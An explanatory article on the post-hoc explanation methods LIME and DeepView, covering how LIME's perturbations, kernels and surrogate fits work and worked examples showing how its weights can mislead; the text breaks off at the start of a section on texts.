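# Local explanations of opaque classifiers: how LIME and DeepView work and how far they can be trusted

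## What does it mean to explain a classifier locally?

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, for example by sorting e-mails into spam and legitimate mail or identifying the object in a photograph. A local explanation describes how a classifier behaves for one input or a group of similar inputs, rather than for all inputs. Researchers turned to local explanations because many of the most accurate classifiers are too complicated for a person to understand as a whole. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), lists the parts of an input that counted for or against a prediction. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025. DeepView, a later and less common method, draws a two-dimensional map of how a neural network classifies a region of inputs.

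### Opaque classifiers and decision boundaries

Most modern classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 for every class. The numbers add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's image network Inception a photograph with an acoustic guitar in it. The network returned 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, but predictions made at 0.32 are not guaranteed to be right 32% of the time.

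Some classifiers, such as decision trees, are easy to read. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input, and a reader can trace the path from the first question to the answer. Breiman (2001) grew a large tree from Colorado court records to find out what delayed criminal cases, and showed it to the state's judges. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer. Breiman did not point this out, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

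A random forest gives up that readability for accuracy. It consists of many trees, say 100, each grown with some randomness in the choice of questions, and it predicts the class with the most votes. Each tree is still readable on its own, but nobody can keep 100 of them in mind and see why the vote came out as it did. Breiman therefore graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F. The forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten data sets in his comparison, but the gain varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on images of letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records.

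Deep neural networks are hard to follow for much the same reason. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The arithmetic is simple, but there may be millions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A classifier whose working a person cannot follow is called an opaque classifier, or black box. Some researchers use "black box" more narrowly, for a model that outsiders can only query by giving it an input and seeing the output. A model is often a black box in both senses, but someone who has every weight of a network may still be unable to follow it.

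A classifier, however complicated, divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. If there are two classes and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to one of them for the input *x*, the boundary normally lies where *f*(*x*) = 0.5. When an input consists of only two numbers, the boundary is a curve in the plane, and a computer can draw it by running the classifier at every position and colouring each one by the predicted class. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10^924 images to try.

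### Ways to explain a classifier

One response is to avoid opaque models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable in the first place, and that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to "perpetuate bad practices". Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that readable models are less accurate or less flexible, and that a linear model with five to ten features may be enough for medical scoring but is no use for text. Breiman's error rates suggest that both sides have a case. On the diabetes records, a single tree is only about one percentage point less accurate than the opaque model, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept an opaque model for so small a gain. On the letters, however, the tree makes more than three times as many errors.

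Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a model's "inherent" interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a set of weights that some language networks compute over the words of a text. Researchers had taken these weights to show which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

LIME and DeepView are post-hoc methods, which explain a model's behaviour after training without changing the model. Some post-hoc methods are model-specific. They use the model's internals, such as a network's activations, so they work only on certain kinds of model. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's outputs for given inputs, so they work on a forest, a network or a system behind a company's web interface. Post-hoc methods also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour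 over a whole population of inputs, for example by plotting how the average prediction changes with a patient's age, while a local explanation covers a single case or its surroundings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, treats these distinctions as independent, so a post-hoc method can be local or global, and either model-specific or model-agnostic.

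### The bet on simplicity close up

Local explanation assumes that a function too complex to describe as a whole may be simple near any one point, just as a builder can treat the ground as flat although the Earth is curved. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a completely faithful explanation of a complex model would often have to be the model itself, so an explanation short enough to read should at least match the model's behaviour near the prediction.

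A straight line can approximate a classifier's curved boundary closely near one point, but the approximation can get worse farther away. Suppose a classifier takes two measurements, *u* and *v*, and predicts class A whenever *v* is greater than *u*². Its boundary is the parabola *v* = *u*², and the tangent line at the point where *u* and *v* are both 1 is *v* = 2*u* − 1. The vertical gap between the curve and the line is *u*² − (2*u* − 1) = (*u* − 1)². The line is therefore off by 0.01 when *u* is 0.1 away from 1, and by 1 when *u* is a whole unit away.

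Close to the point, the line is an excellent summary. It shows that raising *v* favours class A and that raising *u* counts against it twice as strongly. Near *u* = 0 the boundary is flat and only *v* matters. Near *u* = −1 the slope has reversed, and raising *u* now favours class A. Each of these descriptions holds only near its own point. In one respect, a single line fitted to evenly spread points of the boundary between *u* = −1 and *u* = 1 is worse than any of them, because it is flat by symmetry and so suggests that *u* doesn't matter, when it matters almost everywhere.

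The bet can also fail if the boundary has a fine ripple, as in *v* = *u*² + 0.05 sin(100*u*). This curve never strays more than 0.05 from *v* = *u*², yet its slope near *u* = 1 swings between about −3 and 7. A line fitted over a stretch of 0.3 to either side still has a slope close to 2 and describes the boundary's general course well. A line fitted over a stretch of 0.005 follows the ripple and, depending on its exact position, may reverse the apparent effect of *u*. Both lines are local, and which is the better explanation depends on whether the reader cares about tiny or moderate changes to the input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that "local" is a loose term, since it means close according to some measure of distance that a person has to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even in the immediate vicinity of the input, there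 may be no faithful linear explanation.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tried this on the "two moons", a standard test case in which two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, are separated by a winding boundary. They trained a random forest on 1,000 such points and drew the straight boundaries that LIME produced for three of them. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, closer to the overall trend of the data than to the nearest stretch of boundary. For one point, the slope had the wrong sign. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, object that the test was unfair to LIME because Laugel's group had switched off the step that sorts numerical values into ranges, and much of LIME's locality on such data comes from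 that step.

The objection does not apply to a later experiment that did not use LIME. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on the two-moons dataset and picked 50 places on its boundary. Around each place he scattered random points and fitted a simple model with a straight boundary to the network's outputs. He then measured the squared difference between the two models' probabilities on fresh points. It averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094, about twice as large, within 0.3 units of the chosen place. At the chosen places, the simple model's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

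This is mostly because the sample was too wide. Burger's points had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, roughly the radius of a moon, so only 4.3% of them fell within 0.3 units of the centre, and the fit mainly reflected the other 95.7%. He also chose places on a winding boundary, where a straight line fits worst, and the figures would presumably be better deep inside a moon. Still, centring the sample on the input of interest did not make the result local.

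### LIME and DeepView

LIME uses a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, in which closer copies count for more. The output is a short list of the linear model's weights. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Sokol and colleagues complain that people often mistake LIME for the whole idea of surrogate explanation, although one could also alter the inputs differently or fit a small decision tree instead of a linear model.

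Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) observe that most methods explain single decisions and few show a stretch of the decision boundary, although textbooks commonly introduce classification with a coloured scatter plot. Their method, DeepView, places a chosen set of inputs in the plane and colours the background by predicted class, with stronger colour where the prediction is more certain. In one demonstration, they mapped how a 20-layer network classified 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A viewer can see which classes adjoin and spot an image that lies in a small region coloured for the wrong class. The map doesn't list features, so it doesn't explain why an image appears where it does. Schulz and colleagues call DeepView complementary to methods that explain single decisions, and suggest using the two together.

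DeepView constructs a synthetic input for each position in the background and runs the network on it. Unlike LIME, it doesn't use a simple surrogate model in place of the network. It approximates when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two and when it chooses a synthetic input for each position. The colours therefore show the network's actual predictions, but the inputs may be quite unlike the ones a viewer imagines at those positions. LIME's weights may mislead for a different reason, which is that the linear model fits the classifier badly.

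The two methods are otherwise similar. Both are post-hoc and can run on the classifier's outputs alone, although Schulz and colleagues designed DeepView with deep networks in mind. DeepView's scope is wider than LIME's but still far from global. It covers only the region around the data the user selects, so a different selection gives a different map.

### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is faithful, stable or plausible, and these properties have little to do with one another. Fidelity is how closely the explanation reproduces the classifier's outputs in a stated region around the input. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone repeats the procedure or alters it slightly. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

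None of these guarantees the others. A method that returned the same three words for every document would be perfectly stable but useless. Several different explanations can also match the classifier's outputs equally closely. Breiman describes the same situation in ordinary statistics, where equations built on quite different variables can predict a quantity about equally well but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore set a more demanding standard, faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning process and not only its answers. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg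 doubt that any method will always be faithful, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or neighbourhood of inputs.

Plausibility causes the most trouble in practice because it is the only one of these properties that a reader can judge by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The judge can't catch the error by reading more carefully, because anyone who knew the model well enough to spot it would not need the explanation. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and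 random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would show how the model made its predictions.

Fidelity is also limited because it measures how well an explanation matches the classifier, not whether the classifier is right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong decision. Similarly, Burger notes that a surrogate which imitates a model well will also imitate its mistakes.

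Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. When this classifier mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf, a faithful explanation has to point to the snow. An explanation that pointed to the animal's ears and muzzle would look more sensible to most people, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

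## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME makes altered copies of an input. The copies are called perturbations, and the original is called the target input. LIME hides some patches of a photograph, removes some words from a text, or changes the values in some columns of a table row.

### The algorithm

Classifiers often work on numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Many text classifiers, for example, turn each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore state the explanation in an interpretable representation, which consists of parts that a person can recognise, such as the distinct words of a text. If the target input *x* has *d*′ such parts, LIME describes it by a list *x*′ of *d*′ ones, where each 1 means that a part is present. The algorithm then runs as follows:

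1. Switch some of the ones in *x*′ to zeros. Chance decides both how many parts to switch off and which ones. The result is a new list, *z*′.
2. Turn *z*′ back into a real input *z*, for example a text without the words that *z*′ marks as absent.
3. Run the classifier on *z* and record *f*(*z*), the probability of the class in question.
4. Give the perturbation a weight πₓ(*z*), which is larger the closer *z* is to *x*.
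5. Repeat all this *N* times, for example 5,000 times.
6. Choose the *K* parts that best predict the recorded probabilities, and fit a linear model to the weighted data using only those parts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately, so the guitar photograph from the 2016 paper has three explanations, one for each of three classes. The explanation for the incorrect label, electric guitar, highlights the fretboard, which makes the classifier's mistake look understandable.

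Behind these steps is an optimisation problem. The explanation ξ(*x*) is the model *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*G* is the set of models that may serve as explanations. It could contain decision trees or lists of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models. *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates the classifier *f* near *x*, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Without Ω, the best approximation might have hundreds of weights and be no easier to understand than the classifier.

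For a linear model, *g*(*z*′) is a weighted sum of the ones and zeros in *z*′, and the loss is

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all perturbations. Each term is the squared difference between the classifier's probability and the linear model's, multiplied by the weight of that perturbation. *D* measures distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. A perturbation at distance 0 has a weight of 1, one at distance σ has 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has 0.02. The classifier receives the real input *z*, while the linear model receives only the list *z*′, so an explanation can consist of words even if the classifier works on embeddings.

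For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the model to *K* parts by setting Ω to zero if it uses at most *K* and to infinity if it uses more. Trying every combination of parts is impractical, since a text with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion different sets of ten. They instead use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. Under a very strong penalty, every word has zero weight, and more words enter the model as the penalty weakens. LIME takes the *K* words selected by the lasso and fits the model again by weighted least squares without the penalty, which would otherwise shrink the weights.

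LIME's running time depends on the number of perturbations and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the data set. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

### Text, images and tables

The type of input determines what counts as a part, how to switch it off and how to measure distance. Ribeiro also published a software package, whose defaults differ from the paper in several places.

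When LIME switches off a word in a text, it deletes every occurrence of that word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives formulas for the software's procedure. If a text has *d* distinct words, the software picks a number *s* from 1 to *d*, all equally likely, and deletes *s* distinct words at random. On average, a perturbation loses about half of its distinct words. With 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 5,000 perturbations are missing just one. The software measures distance as the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the lists *x*′ and *z*′ and here equals 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*). At the default kernel width, a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14. For classifiers that are sensitive to word order, users can have LIME treat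 each occurrence of a word as a separate part, and the software then replaces each switched-off occurrence with a placeholder.

For images, a separate algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. In the paper, a superpixel that is switched off turns grey. The package's code, copied on uithub, fills it with the patch's own average colour unless the user chooses another. Each superpixel has an even chance of being switched off. In an image with 50 superpixels, about 97% of the perturbations have between 18 and 32 switched off, and the kernel gives these a weight between 0.28 and 0.73. The software always includes the original image, but the sample will almost certainly contain no images with only two or three superpixels switched off. A narrower kernel can't fix this, because it only reweights the images already sampled.

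Tables need another approach because a value such as a patient's age can't be deleted. According to its documentation, the LIME package by default divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. In the package's tests on iris flowers, the bins for petal length are up to 1.60 cm, 1.60 to 4.35 cm, 4.35 to 5.10 cm, and longer. For a flower with 4.5 cm petals, the part is "petal length between 4.35 and 5.10 cm", and it counts as present in any perturbation that falls into the same bin. The software picks bins at random in proportion to how common they are in the training data, so each column's value falls outside the target's bin about three times out of four. The classifier needs actual numbers, so LIME draws them at random from a bell curve fitted to the data in each bin and cut off at the bin's edges, as Sokol and colleagues describe. Columns that hold categories,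 such as a patient's sex, work the same way without the bins.

The weight for petal length thus compares petals inside the range with all petals outside it, both shorter and longer. If the classifier gives shorter petals a higher probability and longer petals a lower one, the two effects can cancel out, and petal length may get a weight near zero even though it strongly affects the prediction.

For tabular data, the distance between a perturbation and the original is the square root of the number of columns whose values fall in a different bin. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the total number of columns. Since the maximum distance and the kernel width grow in proportion, even a perturbation that changes every bin keeps a weight of 0.41. The kernel therefore does little to make the explanation local, and its locality depends mostly on the bins.

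Users can also switch off the bins. The software then draws each number from a normal distribution with the spread of the training data. By default, it centres this distribution on the training average rather than the target input, though users can change this. If the target is a 90-year-old patient in a data set of mostly young people, few of the default perturbations will resemble her.

The main defaults are as follows:

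| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Distinct words | Superpixels | The target's bins and categories |
| Classifier runs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Maximum number of parts in the model | 10 | 100,000 (in practice, all) | 10 |
| Final fit | Ridge regression | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |

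The kernel widths for text and images are equivalent even though the numbers are very different, because the software multiplies the distance by 100 for text only. The code also uses the square root of the paper's kernel, so a width of 25 in the software corresponds to about 35 in the paper's formula.

The software uses the lasso only if the user asks for it. By default, if the user wants six parts or fewer, it adds them one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the fit most. If the user wants more than six, it fits a model with all the parts and keeps those with the largest weights. The final step, ridge regression, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau regard this pull as negligible in practice, because there are 5,000 perturbations and only a few dozen words. The software also fits a constant term, which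 the paper's formula omits. The code was last changed in July 2024, according to a May 2025 record of the repository (Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*), so these defaults are probably still current.

### A worked example: "not good"

Suppose a text consists of the two words "not good" and a classifier returns the probability that the text is positive. The text has only four possible versions, so it is easy to try them all. The last three columns show different ways to weight them.

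| Text | Probability of positive | Equal weights | Each deletion halves the weight | Each deletion cuts the weight to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the four texts weighted equally, the least-squares fit gives each word a weight equal to the average probability of the texts with it minus the average of the texts without it. For "not", the averages are (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, so its weight is −0.4. For "good", they are (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 and (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, so its weight is +0.1.

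The +0.1 is the average of two opposite effects. If "not" is present, adding "good" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2. If "not" is absent, adding "good" raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4.

A kernel gives texts that resemble the target more weight in this average. If each deletion halves a text's weight, the two texts with "not" have two thirds of the total, and the weight of "good" becomes ⅔ × (−0.2) + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0. The effect of "not" is −0.7 if "good" is present and −0.1 if it is absent, so its weight becomes ⅔ × (−0.7) + ⅓ × (−0.1) = −0.5. If each deletion cuts a text's weight to a tenth, the shares are 10/11 and 1/11, and the results are about −0.65 for "not" and −0.15 for "good". With Euclidean distance and the paper's formula, a kernel width of 1.2 halves the weight with each deletion, and a width of 0.66 cuts it to a tenth.

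| Weighting | "not" | "good" | Linear model's probability for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.35 |
| Halved by each deletion | −0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Cut to a tenth by each deletion | −0.65 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

Deleting "good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, but a reader who sees +0.1 next to the word in the first explanation will probably conclude the opposite. The second explanation wrongly suggests that the deletion would make no difference, and the third has the right sign but understates the effect. The first explanation does correctly give the average effect of "good" over all four texts, but few readers would think to ask for that average.

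The package's introduction explains the weights in terms of deleting words. In its example, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. Removing both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The subtraction works because the effects of these two words are roughly additive, unlike those of "not" and "good".

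The default settings would also get "good" wrong. The software always deletes at least one word, so the real text occurs only once in the 5,000 classifier runs. About half of the perturbations are empty and have almost no weight in the fit. The other half consist of a single word, and they determine the difference between the two words' weights but not their level. The ridge penalty strongly affects the level, though it hardly matters for longer texts. The resulting weights are about −0.33 for "not" and +0.17 for "good". A two-word text is an extreme case, but Mardaoui and Garreau found a similar reversal in a longer document, where the weight of "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 10 in the software's units and positive above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the width. The documentation of ELI5, another implementation of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different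 sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

### Two limits that the inventors conceded

A linear model can't match all four versions of "not good", however they are weighted, because it has to give "good" the same effect with or without "not". With equal weights, it is off by 0.15 on every text. This is a small example of the limit that Ribeiro and colleagues concede for classifiers that are strongly non-linear even close to the target input.

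"Why Should I Trust You?" suggests measuring how well the linear model fits the classifier on the perturbations and showing the result to the user. The LIME software returns *R*², the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. In the example, *R*² is 0.65 with equal weights and 0.94 with the steepest weighting. Even with the higher *R*², the linear model fits the empty text poorly, predicting 1.00 where the classifier returns 0.5. This error barely lowers *R*² because the steepest weighting gives the empty text very little weight.

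LIME is also limited because it can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of superpixels can express what the classifier responds to. By default, the software replaces a patch with its average colour, which in a sepia photograph is also sepia. The classifier's output might therefore barely change however many patches LIME replaces, which may hide the effect of the tone. More perturbations wouldn't help. The user would have to define a different part, such as the image's colour tone, and a way to switch it off.

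### Choosing which explanations to show

A single explanation reveals little about a classifier as a whole, and users don't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose submodular pick, which selects a small, varied set of inputs whose explanations the user should read. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

The procedure first runs LIME on *n* inputs and collects the absolute weights in a table *W*, with one row for each input and one column for each word. It then gives every word *j* an importance *I*ⱼ, the square root of the sum of its column, so that words that matter in many explanations count for more. The coverage of a set of inputs *V* is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

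*c*(*V*, *W*, *I*) = Σⱼ *I*ⱼ, summed over every word *j* with *W*ᵢⱼ > 0 for some input *i* in *V*

The aim is to find the set of at most *B* inputs with the highest coverage. Suppose that LIME has explained five e-mails that a filter marked as spam, and that every weight is 1:

| E-mail | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | free, winner |
| 2 | free, winner, offer |
| 3 | free, offer |
| 4 | invoice |
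| 5 | free |

"Free" appears four times, so its importance is √4 = 2. "Winner" and "offer" have √2 ≈ 1.41 each, and "invoice" has 1. E-mail 2 has the highest coverage, 4.83, so it comes first. After that, e-mails 1, 3 and 5 add nothing, while e-mail 4 adds 1. With a budget of two, the user sees e-mails 2 and 4. Choosing the two e-mails with the highest individual coverage would have shown "free" twice and missed "invoice".

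Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, so the procedure adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the amount an input would add never increases as the set grows. For such functions, this procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

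By default, the software draws 1,000 inputs and selects five. At 5,000 classifier runs per explanation, this takes five million runs. Submodular pick is harder to apply to images because a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues mention comparing superpixels by their colours but leave this to future work. Submodular pick can keep the five explanations from repeating one another, but it doesn't check whether any of them is accurate.

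### One member of a family

In their bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself") framework, Sokol and colleagues divide surrogate explainers such as LIME into three interchangeable modules: interpretable representation, perturbation sampling, and explanation generation, which includes weighting the samples and fitting the surrogate model. Knab and colleagues sort LIME's many variants in nearly the same way, but treat presenting the result as a separate step.

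The modules partly depend on one another. In tables, one could alter the original numbers first and sort them into bins afterwards, so the software would no longer have to generate a number for each bin. But the samples would then have to stay close to the target and still include inputs to which the classifier gives clearly different probabilities, because otherwise the surrogate has nothing to learn from. Without bins, the columns need a common scale, since a weight per year of age and a weight per kilogram are not comparable. Replacing the linear model with a small decision tree changes the explanation from a list of weights to a set of conditions.

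Implementations of LIME also differ. ELI5 can generate perturbations that more closely resemble the original data. A toolbox from DEEL-AI makes 150 perturbations by default and uses Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 45, whereas the original package makes 1,000 for an image and uses cosine distance with a width of 0.25. Reproducing a LIME explanation therefore requires knowing which program and settings produced it.

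## What do LIME's weights measure?

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs with identical settings return slightly different weights. As the number of perturbations grows, the weights settle on fixed values. Since 2020, Damien Garreau and several co-authors have worked out formulas for these values for tables, texts and images. Sampling noise doesn't affect these values, so any fault in them must have another cause. Garreau and his co-authors mostly apply the formulas to models so simple that a person can already tell what the explanation should be. They argue that a method that fails on such models is hard to trust on a deep network. Their analyses leave out the ridge penalty and the step that selects the *K* most useful parts.

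### Tables: a difference between two averages

With unlimited perturbations, the weight of a table column is

weight = (average of *f* inside the target's bin) − (average of *f* outside it)

Both averages are over the perturbations, weighted by the kernel. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives nearly this formula for a very wide kernel, and its general result can be rearranged into the same form.

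Suppose that the function is linear, *f*(*x*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. (A probability can't be linear everywhere, but it may be nearly so over a limited range.) LIME varies the columns independently of one another, so every column except *j* contributes equally to both averages and cancels out. This leaves

weight of column *j* = *a*ⱼ × (mean of column *j* inside the bin − mean of column *j* outside it)

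*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves, as its main theorem, that a slightly modified LIME gives each column of a linear function a weight proportional to its coefficient *a*ⱼ. This coefficient is the function's partial derivative, the rate at which the output rises as *x*ⱼ rises and the other columns stay fixed. The theorem is partly good news, because a column the function ignores gets a weight of zero, and doubling a coefficient doubles the weight.

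The factor in brackets makes the sizes of the weights hard to compare, because it differs from column to column. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on *f*(*x*) = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ in a table with ten columns. The eight unused columns got weights near zero, as they should. The first two matter equally, but their weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying too much on the size of a weight.

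### How an important feature can vanish

The factor can also be zero. For example, suppose a column follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so its quartiles lie at −0.674, 0 and 0.674. The target's value is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674. *Explaining the Explainer* gives each perturbation the weight exp(−distance²/(2ν²)), where the distance is the Euclidean distance between the numbers and ν is the kernel width. After weighting, the column's values follow a bell curve with mean 0.5/(1 + ν²) and variance ν²/(1 + ν²). The mean is near 0 when the kernel is wide and moves towards 0.5 as it narrows.

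The theorem writes the factor as −θ/(α(1 − α)). Here α is the share of the total weight inside the bin, and θ is the variance multiplied by the difference in the curve's height between the bin's upper and lower edges. The factor is therefore zero when the curve is equally high at both edges, which happens when its mean sits at the bin's midpoint, 0.337. Solving 0.5/(1 + ν²) = 0.337 gives a kernel width of about 0.69. For a function that rises by 10 per unit of this column, the formula gives these weights:

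| Kernel width ν | Share of weight below the bin | Share of weight above the bin | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 50% | 25% | +4.3 |
| 1 | 36% | 27% | +1.3 |
| 0.69 | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 27% | −1.1 |

The reversal happens because 0.5 is much closer to the bin's upper edge than to its lower edge. With a wide kernel, most of the perturbations outside the bin lie below it, so being inside the bin means having a comparatively high value. With a narrow kernel, the nearest perturbations outside the bin dominate, and most of them lie just above it, so being inside means having a comparatively low value. At a width of 0.69 the two effects cancel, and a column that drives the output gets no weight. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in practice when they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 in the ten-column example, and the weight of *x*₂ disappeared while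 that of *x*₁ did not.

The surrogate is also inaccurate at the target. For a linear function, its prediction there is the function's value at the average point of the target's bins, not at the target. If the function is 10*x*, the surrogate predicts 3.4 at a width of 0.69, although the true value is 5. Errors from several columns may cancel, but in general the error stays above zero however many perturbations LIME makes. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern on real data. It compares LIME with linear explanations anchored at the target input. On all four benchmarks, the anchored explanations had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

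The software's default avoids this fault but has a similar one. Because it only counts changed bins, a value just outside the target's bin gets the same weight as one far away. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the weights of a linear function then depend on the number of bins but not on the kernel width. Suppose that a column's values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the target's value is 1. With four bins, the target's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5. The other three bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83, so the factor is the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the target's bin runs from −2 to 2 and has a mean of 0. The other four bins also average 0, so the column gets a weight of 0.

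With four bins and a target value of −1, the factor is −3.33, although the function is the same. The sign of a default weight therefore shows only how the target's bin compares with the others, not whether raising the value would raise the output. All inputs in the same bins also share one explanation, even if the classifier treats them differently.

For functions that aren't linear, the kernel width matters under the default distance too. Garreau and von Luxburg found a weight that changed sign with the width when they explained a smooth model of wine data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a test on a random forest trained on German credit records, in which 20% of the weights changed sign after a modest change in width. Some of these weights were presumably close to zero already, but a reader who sees only one width can't tell which weights would change sign.

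### Trees and distant alignments

Decision trees cause a different problem. Suppose a tree returns 1 ("reject the loan") if the applicant is in both the youngest quarter of the data and the lowest quarter by income, and returns 0 otherwise. LIME explains the output for a young applicant whose income is in the highest quarter. The tree returns 0 for her and would at any age.

LIME nevertheless gives her age a positive weight. It varies income as well as age, so some of the young applicants among the perturbations have low incomes, and the classifier rejects them. It rejects none of the older applicants. At the default kernel width, the formula gives about +0.22 for age and −0.11 for income. The income weight makes sense, since a high income protects against rejection. The age weight suggests that being young makes this applicant more likely to be rejected, when for her it makes no difference.

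Garreau and von Luxburg call such weights artefacts. They appear when the target shares a bin with a distant region where the output is high, even if the function is flat around the target. The same happens with random forests and some smooth models. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, where a target is less likely to line up with such a region. LIME provably ignores a column that the model never uses, but it may give weight to one that the model uses elsewhere but not near the target. *Regional Explanations* shows this for a synthetic model, where LIME gave weight to a variable that played no part in the predictions being explained.

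### Texts

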